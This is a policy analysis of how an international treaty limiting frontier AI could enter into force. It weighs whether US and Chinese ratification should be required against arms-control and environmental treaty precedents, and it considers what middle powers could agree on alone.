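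The drafts also differ on amendments. Under MIRI's text, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on it, so the United States and China could change every other party's obligations on their own. The book's draft requires all parties to accept an amendment or, if its council recommends the change, 90 days to pass without any party objecting. MIRI's rule lets the two countries respond quickly to technical progress but gives other governments a reason to hesitate before ratifying.

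Under both drafts, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Miotti's treaty requires only six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. The stricter terms would make it harder for a party to use the treaty's protection and then race ahead. They would also make ratification riskier, so a government unsure of its rival might wait longer.

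### States that stay outside

MIRI's draft and the book's draft both contain terms meant to deter free-riding. Under Article I of MIRI's draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under the book's draft, the treaty's agency would presume approval for chip sales between parties and denial for sales to non-parties.

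Article XII goes much further by allowing a party to respond with cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes if credible evidence shows that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence. Such action would normally come only after measures such as sanctions have failed, and it can be taken against parties and non-parties alike. The parties promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as a provocation and not to retaliate, but the treaty cannot bind non-parties to that promise. Both drafts rely on a contested interpretation of the UN Charter, under which the right of self-defence allows pre-emptive action. These terms make most sense if the United States and China have both already joined, since a group of smaller states could hardly enforce them against either.

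Without a special arrangement, the rule against outsiders would also apply to Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates its membership of any treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, which the parties want to control. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

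Miotti's draft includes no such penalties. It bars parties from transferring systems above the cap and requires them to report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto there, so the Council could not act against either of them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses a milder form of pressure. Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify states that meet safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

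| Treaty or draft | States named | Ratifications required | Are early ratifiers bound? | Treatment of non-parties | Can the United States or China block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | None | Any two | Yes, 60 days after the second ratification | No special penalties | No |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | The United States and China, as first council members | No clause; by default, all negotiating states | No | Loss of access to AI chips; possible sanctions or attack | Yes, if it takes part in the negotiations |
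| The book's draft, 2025 | None as ratifiers; five permanent members have council seats | No clause; by default, all negotiating states | No | Much the same as in MIRI's draft | Yes, as could any other negotiating state |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None | Five, including three Council of Europe members | Yes, three months after the condition is met | Any country may join if it accepts the terms | No |

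### Stages, risk triggers and separate protocols

A treaty can bring its duties into effect at different times. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading from the present to their agreement, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both governments start tracking chips. In the second, the governments set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems once a year, and warn each other before very large training runs. The two governments' planned mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents would be a measure of this sort.

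The third stage includes negotiations on binding limits and joint tests of ways to verify them, and the formal agreement comes only in the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, its development. The early steps are political commitments, so neither country would need to ratify them. But the plan sets no date or test for moving from one stage to the next, so either government could stop at the second stage without breaking a legal duty.

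Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which developers working above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced systems, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That condition does not depend on a rival joining the treaty, so on its own it might require an American developer to stop while a Chinese competitor outside the treaty carried on. The network would also need a Chinese member, but in early 2025 China had no official national institute. Five Chinese institutions did similar work between them.

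The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, provides for a joint laboratory. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only this laboratory could develop models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above that range. A state that joined would give up its own work in that range in exchange for a common project. The value of this exchange would depend heavily on whether the United States and China, with their researchers and chips, also joined.

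Other researchers would start with a general framework convention and add protocols later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols. Each protocol can have its own entry-into-force condition, as the Kyoto Protocol did under the UN climate convention. A general AI convention could therefore take effect after a modest number of ratifications and set up a secretariat and reporting rules. A separate protocol capping frontier training could require ratification by the United States and China, so a holdout could delay the cap without blocking the rest. MIRI's team also expects several agreements rather than one, as happened with nuclear weapons.

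## The case for binding no one until the United States and China have both ratified

A government that limits its own AI companies while its main rival does not may lose its lead or fall further behind. Supporters of making limits conditional on both powers think fear of this will decide whether Washington or Beijing accepts any limit on frontier AI. A two-power clause addresses that fear because neither government could end up bound alone. It also prevents either government from benefiting from the other's restraint while staying free itself, since its refusal to ratify would keep the other free too.

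The first country to ratify would risk little. Until both had ratified, its companies could carry on as before, and its government would have only the modest duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Who makes both powers a precondition

Wagman (2026), a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, makes the underlying argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She argues that "restraint is rational only if each side has sufficient confidence" that the other is restrained too. If American laboratories slowed down and China's did not, the United States could lose a strategic advantage. If China held back its developers but suspected that the United States was secretly making progress, it would have strong reason to defect.

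Scher and colleagues call the two countries "essential stakeholders" and estimate that neither could achieve much alone. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues consider the two powers' participation necessary but not sufficient.

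Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more qualified view. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps, and only the last, global coordination, depends on China. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators permanent access, without waiting for anyone else. But Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Asked whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he called it "the toughest dilemma", according to CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*.

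Opponents of limits use the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", so slowing down would let China win. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that rushed regulation would make the United States lose the race, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A Chinese account linked to state media made a similar demand, saying that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

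A clause that binds no one until the United States and China have both ratified would work only if both governments preferred limits on both to limits on neither. Wagman thinks they should, because neither would benefit from losing control of its systems. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds that unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A leader who believed that would have less reason to want to win an AI race. But President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who holds that view may prefer an open race even if his rival offers to stop.

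The terms could also put off a government that wants mutual restraint in principle. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A cap that froze the present gap between the two countries might do that, even if it bound both at the same moment.

### Three treaties with short lists

Three arms control treaties earlier than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union before entering into force, and each treaty took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the best-known failure of a listed-state clause, has a much longer list of 44 states.

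| Treaty | Ratifications required | First signed | Entered into force | France and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The three named states | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | Neither has joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The three, plus any 40 other signatories | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Both joined in 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The three, plus any 19 others | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | Both joined in 1984 |

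The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its three original parties had failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban, so they left out underground testing and banned tests only where they could detect each other's explosions from a distance. They finished the text in Moscow in July 1963. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and all three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October, 66 days after signing.

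France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first nuclear device a year after the treaty took effect, did so until 1980. Together they set off more than 60 atmospheric explosions that the treaty would have prohibited if they had joined. The radioactive fallout was harmful, but the three original parties could tolerate it because both countries were far behind them in nuclear weapons. If the treaty had also required ratification by France and China to take effect, and they had still refused to join, it would not be in force today.

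The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took twenty months to enter into force after opening for signature. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed identical drafts in August 1967. Both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the Senate's approval until the following March. The other 40 ratifications the treaty needed could come from any signatories, so India, Israel and Pakistan could not block it by staying out. India and Pakistan now help to block the test ban by staying out of it.

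France announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China made no such promise and reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, when it was not bound by the treaty. China's absence therefore weakened the treaty's protection against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention took longest, although the United States had renounced these weapons in 1969 and agreed on a common draft with the Soviet Union in 1971. The Senate did not approve it until December 1974 because of a dispute in Washington over whether an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol, covered tear gas and herbicides. France and China did not join until 1984, but their absence did little visible harm, and France had banned biological weapons under its own law in 1972.

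The serious damage to the Biological Weapons Convention came from the Soviet Union, one of the states that had to ratify it before it could take effect. After ratifying, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspectors to find it. The entry-into-force clause had assured Washington that Moscow would accept the same legal duty on the same day, but not that Moscow would comply. A clause requiring both the United States and China to ratify an AI treaty would likewise not assure either country that the other would comply.

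### Why the short lists worked

Every state on these lists had helped write the treaty and wanted it to take effect, or at least wanted the others bound by it. The treaties also required fairly little of them. The nuclear powers could keep testing underground under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require them to disarm by any date. By contrast, the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put India on their list over its objections.

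The United States and the Soviet Union also deposited their ratifications on the same day in all three cases. The clause already protected whichever went first, but neither had to rely on that protection for long. Two governments ready to ratify an AI treaty could also deposit on the same day.

These cases are few, and the same three states account for all of them. They show that a treaty with a short list of required ratifiers can take effect when the listed states want it, but they give no reason to think that a list can make an unwilling state ratify. China's military importance in AI resembles the Soviet Union's in 1963, since the United States would find it hard to accept limits that did not also bind China. But the American and Chinese governments now look more like France and China did then in their willingness to accept limits. Trump has opposed slowing down, and China's foreign ministry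 dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering".

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that Beijing's refusal probably reflects its rivalry with Washington and may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The precedents support using a two-power clause at that point, to finalize an agreement the two governments have already reached.

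### A veto over everyone's safety

Critics object that the clause would let two governments decide whether anyone is protected from a global danger. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, neither the United States nor China signed the call. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world can have any say if those two set the pace.

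Defenders of the clause reply that the two countries already have most of the power it gives them. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article whose figures are best taken as rough. A treaty that neither joined would cover about a tenth of that capacity. Dropping the clause would let that treaty take effect but leave most frontier development untouched.

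This reply is much stronger for the United States than for China. On the same figures, a treaty that included everyone except China would cover 85 per cent of computing capacity. If entry into force required states holding 80 per cent, the United States could block the treaty alone, but China could not. The case for giving China a veto therefore depends more on the United States' refusal to be bound without it than on China's share of computing capacity. That refusal may be reason enough to name China, but it is a political judgement that could change if the American lead grew or shrank.

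The reply also applies only to limits on frontier development. Countries can report AI incidents to each other or test the models sold in their own markets without slowing their companies in a race they are not leading. That is a reason to confine the two-power clause to a separate protocol on training limits.

### Selling a signature

A clause requiring both powers to ratify would let either country hold out for concessions. Russia was in that position after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, because the protocol could then not meet its 55 per cent emissions rule without Russian ratification. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification of the protocol. Russia ratified it that November.

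Supporters can answer that concessions to a holdout may be worth making. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it, and the European Union had its own reasons to want Russia in the World Trade Organization. When two states are both indispensable, each also limits the other's demands somewhat, because a government that asks for too much loses the other's restraint as well. The other state can also apply pressure instead of making concessions. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

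The trouble with this answer is that China would probably ask for an end to the American export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of its reach. Amodei wants to keep the controls even while seeking an agreement. Selling the chips to China would change the balance of power that the AI treaty was meant to hold steady, whereas trade concessions to Russia did not increase anyone's emissions allowance under Kyoto. The two governments would have to settle the future of the controls in the treaty, or the clause would give Beijing a reason to hold out until Washington lifted them.

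### Waiting for inspectors

The clause might also delay inspections, which would be especially harmful for AI because doubts about verification are one of the main reasons for refusing to ratify. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, said in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confidently confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. Governments might never ratify if they first had to trust inspections that could not start until after ratification.

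But much of the work can start before the treaty enters into force. The test ban's signatories set up a preparatory commission and built most of their monitoring network without waiting for all the listed states to ratify, and an AI treaty could create a similar commission from the day of signature. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as "nascent", so researchers would need time to develop it under any entry-into-force clause. Scher thinks about three factories make nearly all the main processing parts of AI chips, which would make new production comparatively easy to track if their host countries cooperated. A commission could begin by tracking that production, though it would need American and Chinese consent to inspect data centres in those countries.

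The delay to the limits themselves is harder to make up. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve, and that the minimum size of chip cluster inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. Their draft sets that minimum at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the trend continued, a wait as long as the Partial Test Ban Treaty's would lower the equivalent minimum to about 13. After a wait as long as the Biological Weapons Convention's, inspectors would have to track single chips.

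## The case for binding early ratifiers at once

If a treaty takes effect after a modest number of ratifications, the United States and China can join later. Supporters of this design hope that neither would stay out for good. Once in force, the treaty has a governing body, inspectors, a budget and perhaps rules on trade with outsiders. A government that lost nothing by ignoring a draft may then be worse off if it stays out.

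In the earlier example of three states, C got 6 when A and B restrained themselves and it did not, and joining would have cut its gain to 4. C will therefore join if it loses more than 2 in trade, influence or reputation by staying outside. If restraint reduced C's payoff by 20 instead of 5, joining would take it from 6 to −11, and it would have to lose more than 17 by staying outside before it joined. Early entry into force is thus much more likely to win over a state that was already close to joining.

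### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy their stocks under inspection. It opened for signature in January 1993. Under its entry-into-force clause, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Article XXI*, the convention would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature.

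Hungary deposited the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, which fixed its entry into force for 29 April 1997. The United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had not yet ratified, and they now faced a deadline that neither could change.

The Senate spent 41 months considering the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*. The Clinton administration called off a vote in September 1996 for lack of support. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, then held hearings to discredit the treaty.

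By April the administration could say what the country would lose by missing the date. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright as warning that Americans could not serve as inspectors or sit on the governing board, and that the chemical industry would lose $600 million of business a year. Albright was campaigning for the treaty, so her figure may be high, but the convention does allow only citizens of parties to work for its organisation and only parties to hold one of the 41 seats on its Executive Council.

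The trade restrictions had three levels. Parties could not transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-parties. Three years after entry into force, they also had to stop trading with non-parties in a second group of chemicals, which had some commercial uses. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, exporters needed a certificate from the non-party's government stating how the chemicals would be used. The heads of 53 large American chemical companies told the Senate that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales.

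In mid-April the Senate's leaders agreed to take the treaty out of Helms's committee. His draft resolution attached 33 conditions to American ratification. Senators accepted 28 of them and voted separately on the other five, which Leklem calls "killer" conditions. Two of these would have made American membership depend on particular rivals:

- The first required China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state sponsor of terrorism to ratify before the United States did.
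- The second barred the president from depositing the American ratification until he could certify that Russia had ratified and had given up all chemical weapons activity.

Helms was in effect trying to write into American law the kind of listed-state clause that negotiators had left out of the treaty. Either condition would have kept the United States out of the convention on 29 April. The Senate struck all five conditions and approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

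President Clinton deposited the ratification the next day. Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, followed before the deadline, bringing the number of original parties to 87. Russia missed the deadline. On 25 April its parliament postponed ratification because of "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL 1997). The convention took effect anyway, and its organisation began work the same day. Pakistan joined in October and Russia in November.

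If the treaty had needed ratification by both the United States and Russia to enter into force, the Senate would have faced no deadline. It could have put off its vote again without the United States losing any inspector posts, and the treaty's opponents could have pointed out that Russia was not ready either.

### How much the deadline explains

The date clearly affected when the Senate voted, but it may not have changed many minds. Trent Lott, the majority leader, said he had relied on the advice of senior military commanders and on the "marginal" benefit of the information the treaty would provide. He was also concerned for the credibility of the two presidents who had backed it.

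Supporters also made concessions to win votes. The administration agreed to merge its arms control agency into the State Department. Clinton promised Lott in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other parties abused the articles on sharing chemical technology. The 28 surviving conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern", Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. One barred inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis, and other countries could cite it to seek the same exemption. A deadline puts pressure on a treaty's supporters as well as its opponents, and a large state can use that pressure to extract concessions even without a veto.

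The United States also had little left to give up. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and Colin Powell, a former head of the armed forces, said that the convention "affects no Department of Defense programme". The disadvantages of staying out only had to outweigh a small sacrifice. A cap on frontier AI would require a much larger one, at least from a government that believes the leading country in AI will dominate the others.

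China seems to have been waiting for Washington, but it also seems not to have wanted to be outside the convention on 29 April. Its legislature had approved the convention in December 1996, but the government did not deposit its ratification until the United States had acted, and then did so within days. The two powers joined almost together, as they would have under a two-power clause, although the convention did not require either to join.

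Having an inspectorate mattered again sixteen years later. Syria had refused to join until September 2013, when it joined under threat of American air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. Inspectors reached Damascus by 1 October. Syria turned out not to have declared its whole programme, and its forces used chemical weapons again, but no one could have sent an experienced team in under three weeks if the organisation had still been waiting for every possessor to ratify.

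### The Latin American waiver

The negotiators of the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, found a way to require everyone's ratification without letting anyone block the treaty. As Serrano (1992) recounts in *Common Security in Latin America*, Brazil and Argentina wanted the region's other states to ratify before the treaty bound anybody. Brazil also insisted on guarantees from the nuclear powers. The drafting commission had suggested that five parties would be enough for entry into force. Mexico wanted the treaty in force as soon as possible, partly because it thought this would put a "front of moral pressure" on Cuba, which was refusing to take part.

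Article 28 gave both sides what they wanted. The text, in the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, begins with four requirements:

- Every eligible state in the region must ratify.
- Outside states with territories in the region must ratify a first protocol, which applies the ban to those territories.
- Every nuclear power must ratify a second protocol, promising to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.
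- The parties must conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The second paragraph let each signatory waive any or all of these requirements for itself. A state that ratified with a full waiver was bound at once, together with the others that had done the same, while a state that ratified without a waiver was bound only when all the requirements had been met. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they were to meet and set up its agency.

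That happened in April 1969, when the treaty entered into force, according to *Tlatelolco Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. By 1975 the treaty bound 17 of the 22 states Serrano counted as eligible. Under the four requirements alone, it would have bound none of them until 2002, when Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify.

The waiver had less effect on the states that most needed restraining. Brazil and Argentina had the region's most serious nuclear programmes, but neither was bound. Brazil, like Chile, had ratified without the waiver, and Argentina had not ratified. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to bring the treaty "into full force within two years", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, but Brazil remained suspicious of Argentine and Chilean nuclear ambitions. All three countries fully joined the treaty only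 in 1994. By then civilian governments had replaced military ones, and Brazil and Argentina had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Those changes probably mattered more than 25 years of moral pressure.

The pressure worked better on the outside powers. After Britain ratified the second protocol in December 1969, an American government paper warned that the treaty's parties would propose a critical UN resolution if the United States did not follow. If it did ratify, the paper added, "the onus of this criticism will fall on the Soviet Union". The paper, in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*, gave this as one of several reasons to ratify. The United States ratified in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979, so all five recognised nuclear powers had accepted the protocol within ten years of the treaty's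 entry into force. They gave up little, since none had much reason to threaten Latin America with nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty could copy Article 28 by listing American and Chinese ratification as a requirement that each state may waive for itself. Canada, for example, could ratify with a waiver and be bound immediately. The United States could ratify without one and have no obligations until China had joined. Each power could still avoid being bound before the other, but neither could stop the treaty from binding other states. The risk is that a power could, like Brazil, take credit for ratifying while remaining unbound for decades.

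The treaty also gave cautious states a quick way out. Leaving it took three months' notice, but a state that believed its supreme interests were at stake could cancel its waiver effective the day it gave notice. A similar exit might make it easier for governments to ratify an AI treaty early, although their partners could then rely on them less.

### Trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989. Its negotiators relied on trade restrictions rather than moral pressure. Under the provisions reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to list products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties unless they had objected to the list. They could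 not give new subsidies or credits for exporting equipment to make the chemicals.

A change in the Montreal Protocol's accounting rules gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The protocol limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party had previously counted as consuming 70 tonnes. Under the new rule, it counted as consuming 100 tonnes unless the buyer joined.

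A non-party could avoid the main trade bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully with the protocol's controls and had reported its data. To avoid the bans, it therefore had to accept the same limits as the parties, so it had little to gain by staying outside.

By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified, but the trade rules were only part of the reason. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The American manufacturer DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within five years, so countries were giving up less by joining. The negotiators themselves disagreed about the purpose of the trade measures. Brack, who studied them, reports that some mainly wanted wide participation, while others mostly wanted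 to stop factories from moving to countries outside the protocol.

Other environmental treaties also restrict trade with non-parties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, cites the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste. Shepherd's *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (2014) argued that similar provisions could broaden American participation in a climate agreement. But the Basel Convention, the hazardous waste treaty, normally bars its parties from trading waste with non-parties, and the United States has still never ratified it. The convention allows separate agreements with non-parties, and the United States trades waste with other rich countries under one of them.

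Trade restrictions also work only if the members' trade matters to non-parties. The United States was in the Montreal Protocol from the start, and in 1987 its industry used a third of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals the protocol controlled. An AI treaty without the United States or China would begin in a much weaker position. If its parties banned imports of frontier models from non-parties, they would mostly be cutting themselves off from the best systems, with no good substitutes.

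The Montreal exemption suggests a more practical rule. Parties could allow the sale of any foreign model whose developer accepted the treaty's tests and audits, whether or not its government had joined. An American or Chinese company that wanted access to those markets would then have to comply even before its government joined.

### Two bans the major powers never joined

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. It required 40 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in March 1999, fifteen months after it opened for signature. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Apart from the general ban on transferring mines, it has no trade penalties against non-parties, so it has influenced them mainly through the stigma it created.

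That stigma had some effect in Washington. In 2014 President Obama gave up the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula and said the United States would otherwise follow the convention's main rules. But no treaty bound the United States to this policy. President Trump dropped it in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine. The convention also doesn't explain all American restraint, since Congress halted exports in 1992, five years before the convention existed.

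The most worrying precedent for binding early ratifiers to anything that affects their security is the Mine Ban Convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had accepted limits that Russia, a hostile neighbour, had not. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and the five countries responded to the more immediate danger by withdrawing from the convention. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026.

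The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had even less effect on the states it was aimed at. It took effect in January 2021, three months after its 50th ratification, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The United States, Britain and France said when it was adopted in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. All nine have continued to modernise their arsenals since it took effect, and China has added more than 200 warheads, by outside estimates.

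Supporters of the treaty see slower changes. Germany and Norway, which rely on NATO's nuclear protection, sent observers to the parties' first meeting in 2022. Some pension funds and banks have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, although several had done so before the treaty existed. These effects are small, and none has made a nuclear-armed government disarm. A nuclear-armed state loses almost nothing by ignoring the treaty, because it has no trade restrictions on outsiders and no inspectorate of its own.

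| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | In force | What non-parties lose | Later response of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, with two-thirds of consumption | January 1989 | Trade in controlled chemicals and some products | All joined, some after receiving financial help |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 ratifications | April 1997 | Council seats, inspectors' posts, some chemical trade | The United States and China joined days before, Russia six months after |
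| Ottawa Convention | Any 40 ratifications | March 1999 | Little except reputation | The United States partly complied for a time; none joined |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 ratifications | January 2021 | Little except reputation | None joined |

The two treaties that attracted the major powers imposed material costs on countries that stayed out. But both covered things those powers were already prepared to give up, so it is hard to say how much the costs influenced their decisions to join.

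### What middle powers can usefully promise alone

An AI treaty among middle powers can be useful without the United States and China if it contains obligations that benefit a party even while those two powers remain outside. Critics would expect such a treaty to resemble the nuclear ban, with its parties renouncing something that few of them have while the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, carried on. That objection is right about obligations that benefit a party only if the two powers also join.

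Reporting passes this test. Parties could tell a common secretariat about large data centres and training runs on their territory, which would take little effort. The reports would cover more than the parties' own companies, because American and Chinese developers also use chips in other countries. The secretariat would also learn what normal activity looks like, which it would need to know to recognise a hidden training run.

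Sharing incident reports works even with a few members. A model built in California or Hangzhou can fail in a Brazilian bank or a Korean hospital, so countries without frontier developers will still have failures to report. If several of them pooled their records, they might spot a dangerous pattern before the developer's own government did. The United States and China might then want access, much as American officials in 1997 wanted to take part in inspections. Parties should probably share urgent warnings with everyone, since withholding one could get people killed, and reserve detailed records for members.

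Domestic licensing would give middle powers some influence over companies they do not host. A party could require a licence before anyone sold or deployed a frontier model on its territory, and the treaty could make one set of tests valid in every member state. Developers might delay releases in one small country that required a licence, but they would be less willing to give up thirty markets at once. Licensing would not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally in its home country. The Council of Europe's AI convention could be a legal starting point for such cooperation, but it has no common testing system.

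Early ratifiers could also pay for an inspectorate. Its inspectors would need ways to check how a data centre is being used without exposing trade secrets, and they could develop and test these methods in the parties' own facilities. If the United States and China later agreed on limits, they could use its trained staff. They might still refuse to use an organisation others designed, so the founders would be wise to reserve council seats for both countries and let them review the inspection rules when they join.

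Caps on training are different because a French company that stopped below a cap would lose ground to American and Chinese rivals while making the world hardly any safer. Instead of stopping, the company could move the training run to a country outside the treaty, just as negotiators in Montreal feared that chemical factories would relocate. A cap could also weaken support for the rest of the treaty, since voters would see it holding back only their own companies. A cap set far above anything the parties' developers planned would avoid these problems, but only because it would not restrict those developers.

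Drafters could put the cap in the same treaty instead of a separate protocol, with a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The other duties could take effect after, say, 20 ratifications.

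## The case for a United States–China agreement first

In this approach, the United States and China would agree on limits on frontier AI before a wider treaty opened to other states. By the time other states had to ratify, both powers would already have accepted the terms and would have little reason to hold up the wider treaty.

### Why two might do better than many

The United States and China would have only their own demands to reconcile. At a larger conference, a country that cares little about AI can hold out for concessions on another issue, and a regional dispute can stall everyone, as South Asia's did with the nuclear test ban. Each power would also see what the other was giving up, which matters most for inspections. An American president might let Chinese inspectors into some data centres if Americans could enter Chinese ones on the same terms. Opening them to a large international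 body would be harder, because most of its members would have no comparable sites to open in return.

The approach has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, before other negotiators had shaped the text. The United States and China made a joint climate announcement in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement.

The claim that two governments reach agreement faster has less support. Washington and Moscow took two and a half years to negotiate their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles, signed in 1972. Dozens of states took about as long to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

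Negotiating a United States–China agreement first moves the risk of a holdout earlier but does not remove it. Under a clause that requires both powers to ratify, other governments finish a treaty and then wait for the two ratifications. If the two powers negotiate first, other governments wait for them to produce a text, and either power can prevent that by letting the talks stall. Other governments would struggle to tell a slow negotiation from a refusal. But they would at least not have worked for years on a treaty that could not take effect, and in the meantime they could agree among themselves on duties that are useful without the two powers, such as incident reports and common tests.

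### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the results modest. In separate accounts of the meeting, the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology.

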